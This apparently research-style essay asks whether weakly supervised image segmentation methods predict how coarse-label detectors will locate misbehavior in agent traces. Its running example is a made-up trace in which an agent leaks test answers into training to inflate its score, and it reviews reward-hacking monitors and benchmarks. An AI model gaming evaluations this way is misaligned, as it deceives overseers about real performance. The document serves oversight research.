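# Locating model misbehavior from coarse labels: what image segmentation predicts for text and agent traces

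## Coarse labels, fine-grained maps and the ways a map can be wrong

Weakly supervised localization is the task of finding where something lies in a larger whole when the available labels describe only the whole. In computer vision, the whole is an image, the label is a word such as "dog", and the task is to find the pixels that show the dog. People who oversee language models face a similar task with text when they know that an answer contains a false statement, or that an AI agent cheated during a long task, and want to find the sentence or step where it happened. A *coarse label* applies to a whole image, document, response or run and gives no location. A *map* scores each small unit of the whole by how strongly it is marked.

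Take an agent, meaning a language model that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. Its task is to train a program that sorts customer reviews into positive and negative, and its score depends on a set of test reviews that it must not train on. The full record of such a run, with its messages, reasoning, commands and results, is a *trace*. This one has ten steps:

1. The agent reads the instructions and lists the files.
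2. It trains a first model on the training data.
3. It tries that model on practice data and gets 81 percent right.
4. It opens the file that holds the test answers.
5. It copies the test reviews and their answers into the training data.
6. It repeats the copied reviews ten times over, so that they dominate the training data.
7. It trains a second model on the mixture.
8. It runs the scoring program, which prints 99 percent.
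9. It saves the second model.
10. It submits that model.

The trace has only one label, "misbehaved", but a reviewer needs to know which steps to read. Those are steps 4 to 7. Step 10, where the agent hands in the contaminated model, could also count, but the arithmetic below leaves it out. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls this trick label leakage and classes it as a form of *reward hacking*, in which the agent gets its score by subverting the measurement instead of doing the task.

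A reviewer can read every step of a ten-step trace, but this quickly becomes impractical as traces get longer. Li and colleagues built a benchmark, HackBench, from 169 traces of agents doing machine learning research, 41 with natural hacks and 128 with hacks that the researchers planted. The median trace has 264 commands and more than a million characters, and the median number of hacked commands per trace is one.

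### Why the labels are coarse

Coarse labels are easy to get, often because some process already produces them, as when a program passes or fails its tests. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, point out that automatic evaluators can collect failed runs in bulk, while finding the step at fault takes an expert. Where no such outcome exists, a second language model can read the trace and give a verdict. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, estimate from list prices that one verdict costs roughly one US cent for traces of about ten thousand *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Language models can label single answers in the same way. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, had GPT-4.1 mark each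 answer as a whole as right or wrong, although a few words usually determine which it is.

Marking the steps takes far longer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts look for the *decisive error* in 184 failed runs, which is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, a little under half an hour per run, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their annotations. The annotation guide in *CodeTracer* (2026) suggests where the time goes. The annotator starts from the failing test, finds the step that produced the error, asks which earlier decision led to that step, and repeats this until the preceding steps contain no mistake.

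Detailed labels also take longer to produce for images. Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015) estimated in *What's the Point* that a person needs 20.0 seconds to note which of twenty kinds of object an image contains, and 239.7 seconds to outline the objects.

Even experts who spend hours on annotation disagree about which step is responsible for a failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed agent runs, with an average of 156 steps, and had more than one person annotate some of them. Pairs of annotators picked the same step 40.3 percent of the time, and 38.1 percent of the pairs differed by more than 20 steps. They agreed more often (66.1 percent) on which role in the agent team was responsible. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found more agreement on the responsible component than on the step. It measured agreement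 with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Before any discussion, annotators reached 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging figure, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.82 on the step at which a run turns harmful. But its traces average about 13 steps, and a language model wrote each of them to go wrong at a specific point. Although the statistics are not directly comparable, the most likely reading is that people can agree on where a short trace with a planted fault goes wrong, and agree far less on long natural ones.

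Some of the disagreement may have no right answer, because every step in a malicious run may serve the attack. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) notes that marking all the steps is little help in deciding when to intervene, but marking only the step that carries out the attack may understate the preparation. It is similarly unclear whether to mark step 4 of the example, since opening a file harms nothing by itself.

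Most datasets of agent misbehavior label only whole runs. Felicia and colleagues list seven agent-safety benchmarks that assign one yes-or-no label to each completed run, and *AgentDrift* (2026) adds ATBench, a set of 1,000 tool-use traces with safety verdicts but no step labels. Finer labels are starting to appear. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on over a million labeled *chunks*, each a stretch of a trace containing one request, action or explanation. A language model labeled each chunk in several calls that followed a fixed graph of policy questions, and left a chunk unlabeled when the possible outcomes conflicted. Finer labels are therefore available to those who can pay for them and have a written policy precise enough to turn into such a graph.

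### What a map is for

The simplest use of a map is in review, where it shows a person where to start reading. Debugging is a similar use. Developers run an agent system on a benchmark, look for the part that caused each failure and repair it, but a label that only says "failed" doesn't show them where to look.

A bare "correct" label can be worse, because nobody looks for mistakes in the trace. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that answered a trivia question correctly. One agent spent eight search cycles on answers the team could not use (Charlie Chaplin, then Marlon Brando). Another was checking whether a man was an actor, and it answered "yes" even though it had reasoned that he was a software engineer.

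A map can help stop a run in time only if it is available while the run is still going. Felicia and colleagues compare two imaginary detectors that each judge 90 percent of runs correctly. One raises the alarm at step 4 of 20 and the other at the last step, so only the first can prevent anything, even though their accuracy over whole runs is the same.

For this purpose developers often use a *probe*, a small classifier applied to a language model's *activations*, the internal numbers the model computes for each token. Since the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe can score every token with little extra computation. Alfano and colleagues want the score to rise at a harmful request, fall back below the alarm level if the model refuses, and rise again if the model later begins to help. Developers often trained earlier probes on one label per turn or per conversation. Alfano and colleagues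 note that such labels make it hard to tell whether a probe can separate a harmful request from the harmless reply to it.

The last use is filtering training data to keep some kinds of knowledge out of a language model. Deleting whole documents also removes a lot of harmless text. With a map over tokens, a developer can remove only the unwanted words. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material.

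### Learning places from labels that have none

The usual formal framework for this kind of training is *multiple instance learning*, in which the training data come in bags of items. A bag is positive if it holds at least one positive item and negative if it holds none. Niu and colleagues apply this to false statements by treating each answer as a bag and its tokens as the items. In the running example, the trace is the bag and the ten steps are the items.

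A "clean" label means that none of the ten steps contains misbehavior, while a "misbehaved" label means only that at least one does. The second label leaves 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible sets of bad steps, of which steps 4 to 7 are one. A detector that gives a high score only to step 6 already classifies the trace correctly, so training on the label doesn't push it to find the other three. Image models can have the same problem. Bearman and colleagues describe a training objective for image-level labels that encourages a high score on at least one pixel of each object class present. The *class activation map*, which is made by applying a classifier's final weights at each location instead of to the average over locations, also starts from a classifier that learned only what the whole image contains.

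The other half of the definition, that a negative bag contains no faulty steps, can fail too. If the label records only the outcome, the trivia run above counts as a negative bag even though it is full of faulty steps.

### Three errors on ten steps

To compare a map with the truth, we first pick a threshold and mark every unit that scores above it. *Precision* is the share of marked units that belong to the misbehavior. *Recall* is the share of the misbehavior that the map marks. *Intersection over union* (IoU) combines the two by dividing the number of units marked in both the map and the truth by the number marked in either.

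A map can be wrong in three ways. *Under-localization* means it misses part of what it should mark, which lowers recall. *Over-localization* means it marks units it should not, which lowers precision. *Displacement* means its highest score is on the wrong unit, typically one that led up to the misbehavior or followed from it. Here is one map of each kind for the example, where the misbehavior is in steps 4 to 7.

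| Steps marked | Error | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | under-localization | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 1 to 9 | over-localization | 4/9 = 0.44 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| 8 to 10 | displacement | 0/3 = 0.00 | 0/4 = 0.00 | 0/7 = 0.00 |

The second map has a much higher IoU than the first, even though it helps a reviewer less. It saves the reviewer from reading just one of the ten steps. The first map marks step 6, which is part of the misbehavior, and anyone who reads that step will look at the ones around it. A map that marked all ten steps would hold no information, yet it would score 0.40 and also beat the first. This is partly because the trace is short and four of its ten steps are misbehavior. In a trace of 264 commands with a single hacked one, marking everything gives an IoU of 1/264, or about 0.004.

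For filtering, the order of preference may well reverse, since the first map leaves three of the four bad steps in the data. For stopping a run, it reverses again. Felicia and colleagues give credit for timing only when the first alarm comes at the first bad step or within three steps after it, which here means steps 4 to 7. If each map raises the alarm at the first step it marks, the first map's alarm comes at step 6 and gets credit, the second's comes too early, at step 1, and the third's comes too late, at step 8.

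The third map scores zero on all three measures, although its marks begin right after the misbehavior ends. A reviewer who opens step 8 and sees the jump from 81 to 99 percent will probably work backward and find the cause, but the measures do not distinguish this near miss from a map that points at random. *LongRCA Bench* therefore also counts how often a prediction falls within five steps of the true step.

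All three errors occur outside toy examples. In images, Bearman and colleagues warned that weakly supervised methods are prone to under-localization, settling on a small part of the object. HackBench shows over-localization in agent traces. GPT-5.6 Sol found 68.55 percent of the hacked commands on average, but only 54.84 percent of the commands it flagged were hacks. The best monitor in that test, Claude Opus 5, reached 64.88 out of 100 on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. These monitors are general language models that read the whole trace and were not trained on HackBench's labels, coarse or fine. Their scores therefore reflect how hard the task is and provide little evidence about the effect of coarse labels.

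Displacement can put the alarm after the error or before it. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent that clicks on the wrong thing at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and spends the following steps trying to recover. Failed recoveries can look worse than the original click, so a detector that scores each step separately tends to pick a step that comes too late. They call this *downstream contamination*. Felicia and colleagues found the opposite in a guardrail made of 847 text-matching rules. It caught 86 percent of the harmful runs, but over three quarters of the alarms came on harmless steps before the violation, and their timing was no better than chance.

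The idea of looking to image segmentation comes from Rathi and Radford, who needed labels for individual tokens and had no obvious way to get them, whereas labels for whole documents are fairly plentiful. In their closing discussion, they suggest that work on segmenting images with weak or no supervision could be a useful source of methods, because the task is analogous. Segmentation researchers have also spent a decade learning how masks derived from image labels go wrong, which raises the question of whether those known errors predict the errors of misbehavior detectors.

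There is a decent case that findings from image segmentation carry over to agent traces. In both settings, a model learns from bags, which are groups of items with one label for the whole group, and a single convincing item can be enough to predict that label. One reason for doubt is that each step in a trace builds on the ones before it, whereas the pixels of a dog's head do not cause the pixels of its tail. A mistaken click at step 12 can therefore leave its most obvious evidence at another step. Also, people can usually agree on where a dog ends in an image, but they may not agree on where misbehavior ends in a trace.

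## How segmentation gets a pixel mask from an image label

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "dog", "sofa" or "background", to every pixel in an image. Researchers who have only image labels have mostly used one procedure. They train a classifier on the labels and compute its class activation map. They keep the parts of the map they trust most as *seeds* and spread the seeds to similar pixels nearby. This produces *pseudo-labels*, which are fine-grained labels that come from a model instead of a person. They then train a second network on the pseudo-labels to do the segmentation.

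Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. PASCAL VOC 2012 covers 20 kinds of object plus background, and researchers usually train on 10,582 images and validate on another 1,449. MS COCO 2014 is harder, with 80 kinds of object, about 82,000 training images and about 40,000 validation images. The usual score is mean IoU, the average IoU over all classes, from 0 to 100.

### From a class score to a map

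The class activation map (CAM) comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They worked with convolutional networks, which turn an image into a coarse grid of cells, 14 by 14 in two of their models. For each cell i, the last layer before the classifier holds a list of numbers fₖ(i), one for each visual pattern k that the network has learned to detect. The classifier first averages each pattern over all N cells:

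Fₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ fₖ(i)

It then multiplies each average by a learned weight wₖ and adds up the results to get the score for a class:

S = Σₖ wₖ Fₖ

The averaging discards the location. To recover it, Zhou and colleagues apply the same weights in each cell separately:

M(i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(i)

This is the map. Its mean equals the class score, because the order of the two sums makes no difference:

(1/N) Σᵢ M(i) = Σₖ wₖ (1/N) Σᵢ fₖ(i) = Σₖ wₖ Fₖ = S

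Zhou and colleagues omit the 1/N from the pooling step, so their map sums to the score rather than averaging to it, but the same cells stand out. They also set the classifier's constant term to zero. With a constant term, the score would be the mean of the map plus that constant.

For example, an image might have nine cells, with an animal in four of them. The network has one pattern for heads, with weight 3, and one for bodies, with weight 0.5.

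| Cells | Head feature | Body feature | Map value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head cell | 2 | 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| 3 body cells | 0 | 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| 5 empty cells | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map's nine cells sum to 9, so their mean is 1. The classifier computes the same value from the averages: 3 × 2/9 + 0.5 × 6/9 = 1.

An image label constrains only this mean. A map with 1 in all nine cells would give the same class score, and so would a map with 9 in one cell and 0 in the others. The classification loss is the same for all of these maps, even though they are very different as masks. The heavy weight on the head is realistic. *Cross-Image Region Mining with Region Prototypical Network for Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2021) notes that classifier training tends to suppress less distinctive parts, such as a mammal's torso.

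Averaging does somewhat reward the classifier for responding to more of the object. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version that takes each pattern's maximum over the grid. With the maximum, one body cell in the nine-cell image would add as much to the score as three, so training would not reward detecting the other two. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, the two versions classified about equally well, with errors of 35.0 percent for averaging and 35.6 percent for the maximum. Averaging was slightly better at placing a box around the object, with an error of 56.4 percent against 57.8 percent.

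The original formula needs a network that averages just before its last layer. A later method, Grad-CAM, removes this restriction by using gradients, which measure how much the class score changes when one number in the grid changes. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) describes Grad-CAM as averaging the gradients for each pattern over all cells and using that average as the pattern's weight. In a network that averages just before its last layer, every gradient for pattern k is wₖ/N, so Grad-CAM gives the original map up to a constant factor, with negative values set to zero.

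### From the map to seeds

The simplest way to turn a map into a mask is to keep every cell above some fraction of the peak. Zhou and colleagues used 20 percent, then drew a box around the largest connected region. In the nine-cell image, a 20 percent threshold is 1.2, which keeps only the head and gives an IoU of 1/4 = 0.25. A 10 percent threshold is 0.6, which keeps the whole animal and gives an IoU of 1.

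The lower threshold works perfectly here only because the empty cells are exactly zero. If a patch of grass next to the animal had a value of 0.8, the 10 percent threshold would keep it too, and the IoU would fall to 4/5 = 0.8.

On ImageNet's test images, this thresholding rule had an error of 42.9 percent when the network could make five guesses per image. Zhou and colleagues reduced the error to 37.1 percent with a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes, which they worked out on the validation images. The same kind of network trained on real boxes had an error of 26.7 percent. Pixel masks are a harder test than boxes. Cai and Abhayaratne measured plain CAM at 45.3 on VOC and 20.2 on COCO.

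In *Learning Pixel-level Semantic Affinity with Image-level Supervision for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Ahn and Kwak (2018) choose seeds more cautiously, and their method became a standard part of the procedure. They divide each map by its peak and set the map to zero for any class that is not in the image's label. Each cell gets a background score of (1 − m)^α, where m is the highest object value in that cell, so a larger α lowers the score. A cell counts as a confident part of an object only if m is higher than the background score at α = 4, and as confident background only if the background score is higher than m even at α = 24. All other cells are neutral.

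In the nine-cell image, the head has a value of 1 after the division and a background score of 0, so it is confidently animal. The five empty cells are confidently background. The body cells have a value of 1/6, or about 0.17. They lose to the strong background score, (5/6)⁴ = 0.48, but beat the weak one, (5/6)²⁴ = 0.01, so all three are neutral. (Ahn and Kwak also smooth the maps before this step, which the example leaves out.)

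### Spreading the seeds

Ahn and Kwak then train another network, AffinityNet, to predict whether two nearby cells belong to the same class. Its training examples are pairs of confident cells within a small radius, labeled 1 if the classes match and 0 if they don't. Pairs that include a neutral cell are left out. The method relies on CAMs often being accurate locally even when their overall outline of an object is wrong.

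AffinityNet computes a list of features for each cell. The affinity between two cells is e to the power of minus the distance between their lists, so it is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. The network doesn't learn which class a cell belongs to, and Ahn and Kwak argue that this lets it share what it learns across classes. This is useful in the nine-cell image, where the confident pairs are head with background or background with background. None include the body, so AffinityNet must learn from other images that heads and bodies go together.

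The next step is a *random walk*, which repeatedly replaces each cell's map value with a weighted average of its own value and the values around it. The weights are the affinities, raised to the eighth power and rescaled to sum to 1 for each cell. Ahn and Kwak repeat this 256 times, so the new map is T²⁵⁶M, where M is the original map and T holds the rescaled weights.

Suppose AffinityNet gives an affinity of 1 to any two cells of the animal and 0 to any pair that crosses its outline. One step then sets every animal cell to (6 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.25 and leaves the empty cells at 0. The 20 percent threshold that kept only the head now keeps the whole animal.

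Real affinities are less clear-cut, so Ahn and Kwak raise them to the eighth power. This turns 0.9 into 0.43 but 0.5 into 0.004, so doubtful links have almost no effect. If any links still cross the object's outline, an endless walk would give the object and its surroundings the same value. Too many steps would therefore produce over-localization.

On VOC's training images, the random walk raised mask quality from 48.0 to 58.1. In *Weakly Supervised Learning of Instance Segmentation with Inter-pixel Relations*, Ahn, Cho and Kwak (2019) later trained a network to detect the boundaries between classes and spread the seeds within those boundaries. The network also estimates the rough area of each object, so it can separate two dogs in the same image.

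The last refinement uses a *conditional random field* (CRF), which looks for the pixel labels with the lowest total cost. Li and Boykov (2026), in *CRF Loss is How Networks Should Learn Boundaries in Weakly Supervised Segmentation*, write the cost as

−Σᵢ ln pᵢ(yᵢ) + λ Σ wᵢⱼ [yᵢ ≠ yⱼ]

Here pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability the map gives to label yᵢ at pixel i, and the bracket is 1 if the two pixels have different labels and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢⱼ is larger for pixels with similar colors, and λ sets how much the second term counts. DenseCRF, the version most segmentation papers use, compares all pairs of pixels.

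The map might give a pixel on a dog's leg 0.4 for "dog" and 0.6 for "background". On its own, the pixel would be labeled "background", which has the lower penalty (−ln 0.6 = 0.51, compared with −ln 0.4 = 0.92 for "dog"). But if four pixels of the same color are already labeled "dog" and each disagreement adds 0.2, the penalty for "background" rises to 1.31 and the pixel is labeled "dog". The same arithmetic can mislabel pixels when the dog lies on a sofa of the same color, and Li and Boykov criticize DenseCRF for this kind of error. In Ahn and Kwak's experiment, DenseCRF helped a little, raising the masks' score from 58.1 to 59.7.

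### Training on pseudo-labels

Each pixel takes the class with the highest value, and the researchers train an ordinary segmentation network as if people had drawn these masks. Only this network runs on new images, so those images don't need labels. Ahn and Kwak's best network scored 61.7 on VOC's validation images, while the same architecture scored 80.8 when trained on human-drawn masks. On the test images, it reached 77 percent of the fully supervised score. A weaker architecture reached 86 percent of its own fully supervised score, so the percentage depends partly on how good the fully supervised version is.

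The final network scored slightly higher than its own pseudo-labels, at 61.7 compared with 59.7. The two scores come from different images, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the network averaging out some of the random errors in its training labels. However, the network can learn errors that repeat across many images as if they were part of the class.

Choosing one class per pixel also discards the map's confidence. Suppose the map gives a pixel 0.6 for class A and 0.4 for class B, and B is correct. The pseudo-label is A. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to A, so a network that correctly assigns probability 1 to B gets an infinite loss.

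Li and Boykov keep the probabilities and use a different loss, collision cross-entropy, which is −ln Σ y(c)σ(c), where the sum is over the classes c, y is the map's probability for a class, and σ is the network's. The loss is now −ln 0.4 = 0.92 if the network is certain of B and −ln 0.6 = 0.51 if it is certain of A. If the map is split evenly at a pixel, the loss is the same whatever the network predicts, so the pixel's label has no influence. A separate term encourages neighboring pixels to have the same class unless an outline runs between them.

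With these outlines, training on hard labels scored 40.2 on VOC. Soft labels scored 43.3 with the usual loss and 74.6 with the new loss. The gap probably overstates the harm of hard labels in general, since Li and Boykov kept the boundary term's settings fixed and used maps without the usual cleanup. Several methods that train on hard labels after a cleanup score well above 70.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

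Ahn and Kwak's result is eight years old. The table gives validation scores and names the pretrained models that supplied knowledge of text or outlines.

| Method | Pretrained text or mask models | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Kwak | none | 61.7 | – |
| MoRe (2025) | none | 76.4 | 47.4 |
| DiCLIP (2026) | CLIP, Stable Diffusion | 78.8 | 48.7 |
| DS-CRF (2026) | DINOv3 with a text model, SAM | 81.1 | 56.5 |
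| ModuSeg (2026) | CorrCLIP, EntitySeg, C-RADIOv4 | 86.3 | 56.7 |
| SAM3 without image labels | SAM3 | 83.5 | 63.5 (2017 version) |
| TAG (2026) | SAM3 | 89.5 | 67.6 (2017 version) |

The figures for MoRe come from the comparison in *DiCLIP* (2026). The scores for DS-CRF, Li and Boykov's method, include a second pass over enlarged and flipped copies of each image. Without that pass, it scores 77.8 and 53.7. *ModuSeg* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *TAG* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) report the highest scores. *TAG* uses the 2017 version of COCO, which has different validation images, so its COCO scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

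On VOC, methods that use image labels have come close to full supervision. In the fairest comparison, where both use the same network, *DiCLIP* reaches 96.6 percent of the score from real masks (78.8 against 81.6), and MoRe, which has no text or mask model, reaches 92.8 percent. Boxes and scribbles no longer have a clear advantage over image labels. *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (2026) compares several methods that share an older network, DeepLabV2. One trained on boxes scores 75.7, one trained on scribbles scores 77.1, and one trained on image labels with CLIP's help scores 74.5. It also lists CoSA-MS, an image-label method with a newer network, at 81.4.

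COCO remains much harder than VOC, with scores 20 to 30 points lower. A 2025 survey, *Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, calls the gap between full supervision and methods based on CLIP or SAM substantial. Results from 2026 have narrowed that gap on VOC, but the COCO scores are weaker evidence that the problem is solved.

Even methods that train only on image labels often use some pixel masks for tuning. Li and Boykov kept the version of their network with the best validation score, and *DiCLIP* reports a search over settings using VOC's masks. This doesn't seem to have inflated the results much, since their scores on VOC's separate test images (81.0 and 78.9) are almost the same as their validation scores. But a team with no masks could not have chosen its settings this way.

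### How much comes from outside the labels

CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions, so it can score how well each patch of an image matches the word "dog". This gives a map without the need to train a new classifier, but the map is poor. In *DiCLIP*, a segmentation network trained on maps from unmodified CLIP scored 12.1 on VOC. The score rose to 72.2 when *DiCLIP* added attention maps from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The attention maps show which patches resemble one another, like the affinities that Ahn and Kwak had to learn from their own seeds.

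The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines the objects in an image without naming them. A common way to use it is to give each outlined region the class whose pseudo-label overlaps it most. Cai and Abhayaratne object to combining SAM with methods that claim to use only image labels, since SAM learned from more than a billion masks on 11 million images. The objection is fair if we count all the masks a method depends on, including those the developer didn't have to draw.

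Li and Boykov's experiments help to show how much SAM's outlines improve the results. With boundaries from *superpixels*, small patches of similar color, their method scored 51.6 on VOC. SAM's outlines did no better at first, at 50.6, because pixels on the edge of an object often mix the object with its background. Widening the outlines by a few pixels raised the score to 77.8 with SAM but only to 64.7 with superpixels. Outlining objects rather than patches of color therefore added about 13 points, but only once the method allowed for uncertainty at the edges.

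He and colleagues rely even more on existing models. Their method uses EntitySeg, another model that divides an image into unnamed regions, and compares each region with a bank of examples from the training images. It then classifies the region by a vote among the 25 closest examples. The method uses image labels only when building the bank, to rule out classes absent from an image. This filter raised the quality of the masks used to build the bank from 68.7 to 78.8 on VOC and from 42.5 to 54.6 on COCO.

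He and colleagues then replaced parts of their system with ground truth to find the source of the remaining errors. Ground-truth masks in the bank raised the VOC score only from 86.3 to 86.7, but raised the COCO score from 56.7 to 62.5. Ground-truth regions at test time raised the scores to 95.7 on VOC and 82.1 on COCO, so most of the remaining error on both benchmarks came from how EntitySeg divided the image.

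Zhu and colleagues found the opposite problem in SAM3, a newer model that segments objects matching a given class name. In one example, SAM3 outlined a cushion accurately, with an IoU of 93.2 percent, but labeled it a pillow. On ADE20K, a benchmark with many more classes than VOC, keeping SAM3's masks and correcting their labels raised the score by 47.2 points. The two findings are compatible because EntitySeg works without class names and often splits complex backgrounds into pieces, while SAM3 draws good outlines but can mislabel them.

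SAM3 also gives the clearest measure of how much the image labels contribute. Without any labels from the benchmark, it scored 83.5 on VOC and 63.5 on COCO. Training on image labels added 6.0 and 4.1 points. The labels helped more on ADE20K and two benchmarks of street scenes and aerial photographs, where they added an average of 20.8 points. When a general vision-language model supplied the labels instead of people, the average gain was still 16.8 points. In these newer systems, the labels mainly help the model name objects, and most of its knowledge of object boundaries comes from pretraining.

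Misbehavior detectors also start from pretrained models, and pretraining gives language models a lot of information about text that isn't in any coarse label. But SAM has no obvious counterpart for misbehavior. A trace is already divided into steps, but the divisions don't show that steps 4 to 7 of the label-leakage run belong to the same hack. The older image methods had to work out an object's extent from their own maps, so their results are probably a better guide to text and traces than the 2026 scores.

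## Why the masks miss parts of objects and spill onto their surroundings

Plain class activation maps miss about a third of the object, and about a third of what they mark isn't part of it. *Reducing Information Bottleneck for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2021) reports a recall of 66.4 percent and a precision of 66.0 percent on VOC's training images. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports a rerun of the same baseline, with a recall of 72.7 percent and a precision of 61.9 percent. The teams may have used different thresholds, since a lower threshold raises recall but lowers precision. But no threshold removes both errors, because they have separate causes.

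### Why weak parts stay weak

The usual explanation for the missing parts is that a classifier responds only to the *discriminative region*, the part of an object that best distinguishes its class from others, such as an animal's head. Working through the arithmetic of training gives a more exact explanation.

For a class that is present in the image, the loss is −ln σ(S), where S is the class score and σ(S) = 1/(1 + e^(−S)) turns it into a probability. S is the mean of the map over its N cells, so training pushes every cell's value upward by the same amount, in proportion to

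(1 − σ(S))/N

This push fades as the score rises. The factor 1 − σ(S) is 0.5 at a score of 0 and 0.0067 at a score of 5, about 75 times smaller. A classifier that reaches 5 on heads alone gets almost no further push to respond to bodies. *Inferring the Class Conditional Response Map for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Sun, Zhang and Barnes, 2021) explains without the formula that the loss is low once the average response is high enough, no matter how widely the response extends. This doesn't depend on pixels, so it also holds for a score averaged over the steps of a trace.

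The weights explain why the scores of heads rise faster than those of bodies, even though training pushes equally on every cell. In images that contain the class, training raises the weight wₖ of pattern k in proportion to (1 − σ(S))Fₖ, where Fₖ is the pattern's average over the image. In images without the class, it lowers the weight in proportion to σ(S)Fₖ. Dogs' heads rarely appear in images without dogs, so their weight for "dog" mostly rises. Furry torsos also appear in pictures of cows and horses, which lowers the torso's weight again. Once the heads have raised the scores of the dog pictures, those pictures barely raise the torso's weight, but any cow picture with a noticeable "dog" score still lowers it.

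Lee, Kim and Shim (2022) give an example of a network confusing these textures in *Threshold Matters in WSSS*. The network they trained to label individual pixels marked a cow as both cow and horse. The horse label disappeared when they also gave the network the list of classes in the image.

Sun and colleagues argue that strong features also suppress weak ones. A network's layers contain negative weights, so a strong response to a head could push the response to a nearby body part below zero. Networks commonly set negative values to zero, so the weaker response would be lost. They did not trace this through a network, which they say would be difficult, but they have some indirect evidence. They erased the strongest regions from each image, ran the classifier again without retraining it, and added up the maps. This raised the score on VOC's training images from 48.0 to 50.2.

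That result fits suppression, but scaling could explain it more simply. Researchers usually divide each map by its own peak. Erasing the head lowers the peak, which raises the body's value on the map even if the classifier's raw response to the body has not changed.

### How much of the object gets a response

Sun and colleagues marked every location where the map was above zero. On VOC's training images, these locations covered 84 percent of the object area. In their pictures of sheep, the values are high on the heads and low on most of the bodies. The classifier therefore often responds to nearly the whole object, not only the most discriminative region, but so unevenly that a threshold high enough to exclude the background also removes much of the object.

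The 84 percent figure measures only recall, so a map that was above zero everywhere would score 100. Sun and colleagues call the response "over-complete". Region-CAM, the method of Cai and Abhayaratne, provides stronger evidence that the classifier holds usable information about the weak parts. It adds up gradients from several layers of an existing classifier, then averages them over patches with similar features. On VOC's training images, this raised the score from the plain map's 46.5 to 60.1.

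Lee, Kim and Shim attribute these errors more to the threshold than to the map. Very different maps can give the same class score, as in the nine-cell image, and each needs a different threshold. When they used the true masks to find the best threshold for each image, those thresholds varied widely, even among pictures of dogs.

Suppose that in one image an animal's head has a value of 10, its body 1 and the background 0. In another, the whole animal has a value of 5 and the grass next to it 1. The body in the first image is then at 10 percent of the peak, and the grass in the second is at 20 percent. A threshold would have to be at most 10 percent to keep the body and above 20 percent to leave out the grass. At 15 percent, the setting that Lee, Kim and Shim use in their dog examples, the first mask misses the body and the second includes the grass.

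This is a fair correction to the usual account, but the two explanations overlap. Thresholds have to vary so much because the class score doesn't determine the shape of the map. A team also can't choose the best threshold for each image without the pixel masks it was trying to do without.

### The information-bottleneck account

*Reducing Information Bottleneck* offers a more theoretical explanation. Each layer of a network computes its output from the previous layer alone, so no layer can hold more information about the image than the one before it. In information-bottleneck theory, the ideal internal representation T of an image X with label Y minimizes

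I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets how much predicting the label counts. Such a representation keeps what helps to predict the label and drops everything else. If the head is enough to identify a dog, the body can go.

Lee, Choi and colleagues argue that most of this loss happens in the last layer, because the sigmoid function σ flattens out at both ends. They tested this on images of handwritten 2s and 8s. In a tenth of the images, they added a small circle if the digit was a 2 or a small square if it was an 8. The shape reveals the class but isn't needed to classify the image, since the digit is always there.

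They then measured how strongly each pixel affected each layer of the trained network. The effect of the background faded almost immediately. The effects of the digit and the shape declined gradually until the last layer, where the shape's effect nearly disappeared.

Next, they removed the sigmoid and trained the network a little further. The loss for a class that is present became −min(m, S), which pushes the class score S up at full strength until it reaches m. The effects of both the digit and the shape rose, while the background's stayed about the same. On VOC, with m set to 600, the same change raised the maps' score from 48.8 to 56.5. Part of the gain came from pooling only the weaker cells, but the score still reached 54.8 with ordinary averaging. With extra training but the sigmoid left in place, it reached only 50.5, so the training explains little of the improvement.

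The experiment is good evidence that the loss function matters, but weaker evidence for a bottleneck. A class activation map is computed from weights and features that come before the sigmoid, so the sigmoid cannot filter anything out of a finished map. It can affect the map only through training, by making the gradient shrink at high scores, which is the same mechanism as in the simpler argument above. The digit experiment also measured gradients rather than mutual information, and its added shapes were rare as well as unnecessary, whereas most photographs of dogs include a body.

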